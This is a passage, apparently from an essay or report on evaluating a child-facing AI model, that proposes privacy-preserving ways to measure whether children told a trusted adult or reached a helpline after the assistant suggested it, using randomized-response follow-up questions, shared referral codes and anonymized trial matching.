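An audit with a simulated child can show that the assistant suggested a suitable person to tell, such as a librarian, helped the child work out what to say, and asked about it the next day. It can't show whether a real child would tell the librarian, because the simulated child does so on a schedule set by the test. To learn how often real children don't, someone has to ask them whether they told anyone, preferably without reading what they wrote to the assistant.

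The app could put the question itself. Two weeks after the assistant has helped a child plan to tell someone, it asks her, inside the chat, whether she did. To protect her answer, the app flips a virtual coin on her phone. On heads it sends her true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. The company never learns which kind of answer it received, but it can still work out the total:

share who told someone = 2 × share of yes answers − 0.5.

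If 40% of the answers are yes, about 30% of the children told someone. Protecting the children's privacy this way makes the result less precise. With 2,000 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, compared with two if the app had sent every true answer. Some children will also say yes to please the assistant, and those who have stopped using it won't answer.

Helplines could provide a check that doesn't rely on what children report. When the assistant offers a supported handover, its link could carry the same code for every child. The helpline counts the conversations that begin with that code, and the company counts how often the assistant offered the link. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of offers that led to a counsellor, and neither side needs to see the other's records. The count would include children whose parents would never consent to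 a study, though it would miss a child who rang from a friend's phone.

To find out whether the assistant made the difference, researchers would need to compare children who got different versions of it, as in the trial of two safe versions proposed earlier. The company knows which version each child had, and the researchers know from their own surveys whom each child has told. An independent body could match the two lists using codes in place of names, publish only the totals, and then delete the matched list. It should leave out groups of fewer than about 20 children, because people at a child's school might recognise her in a group that small.
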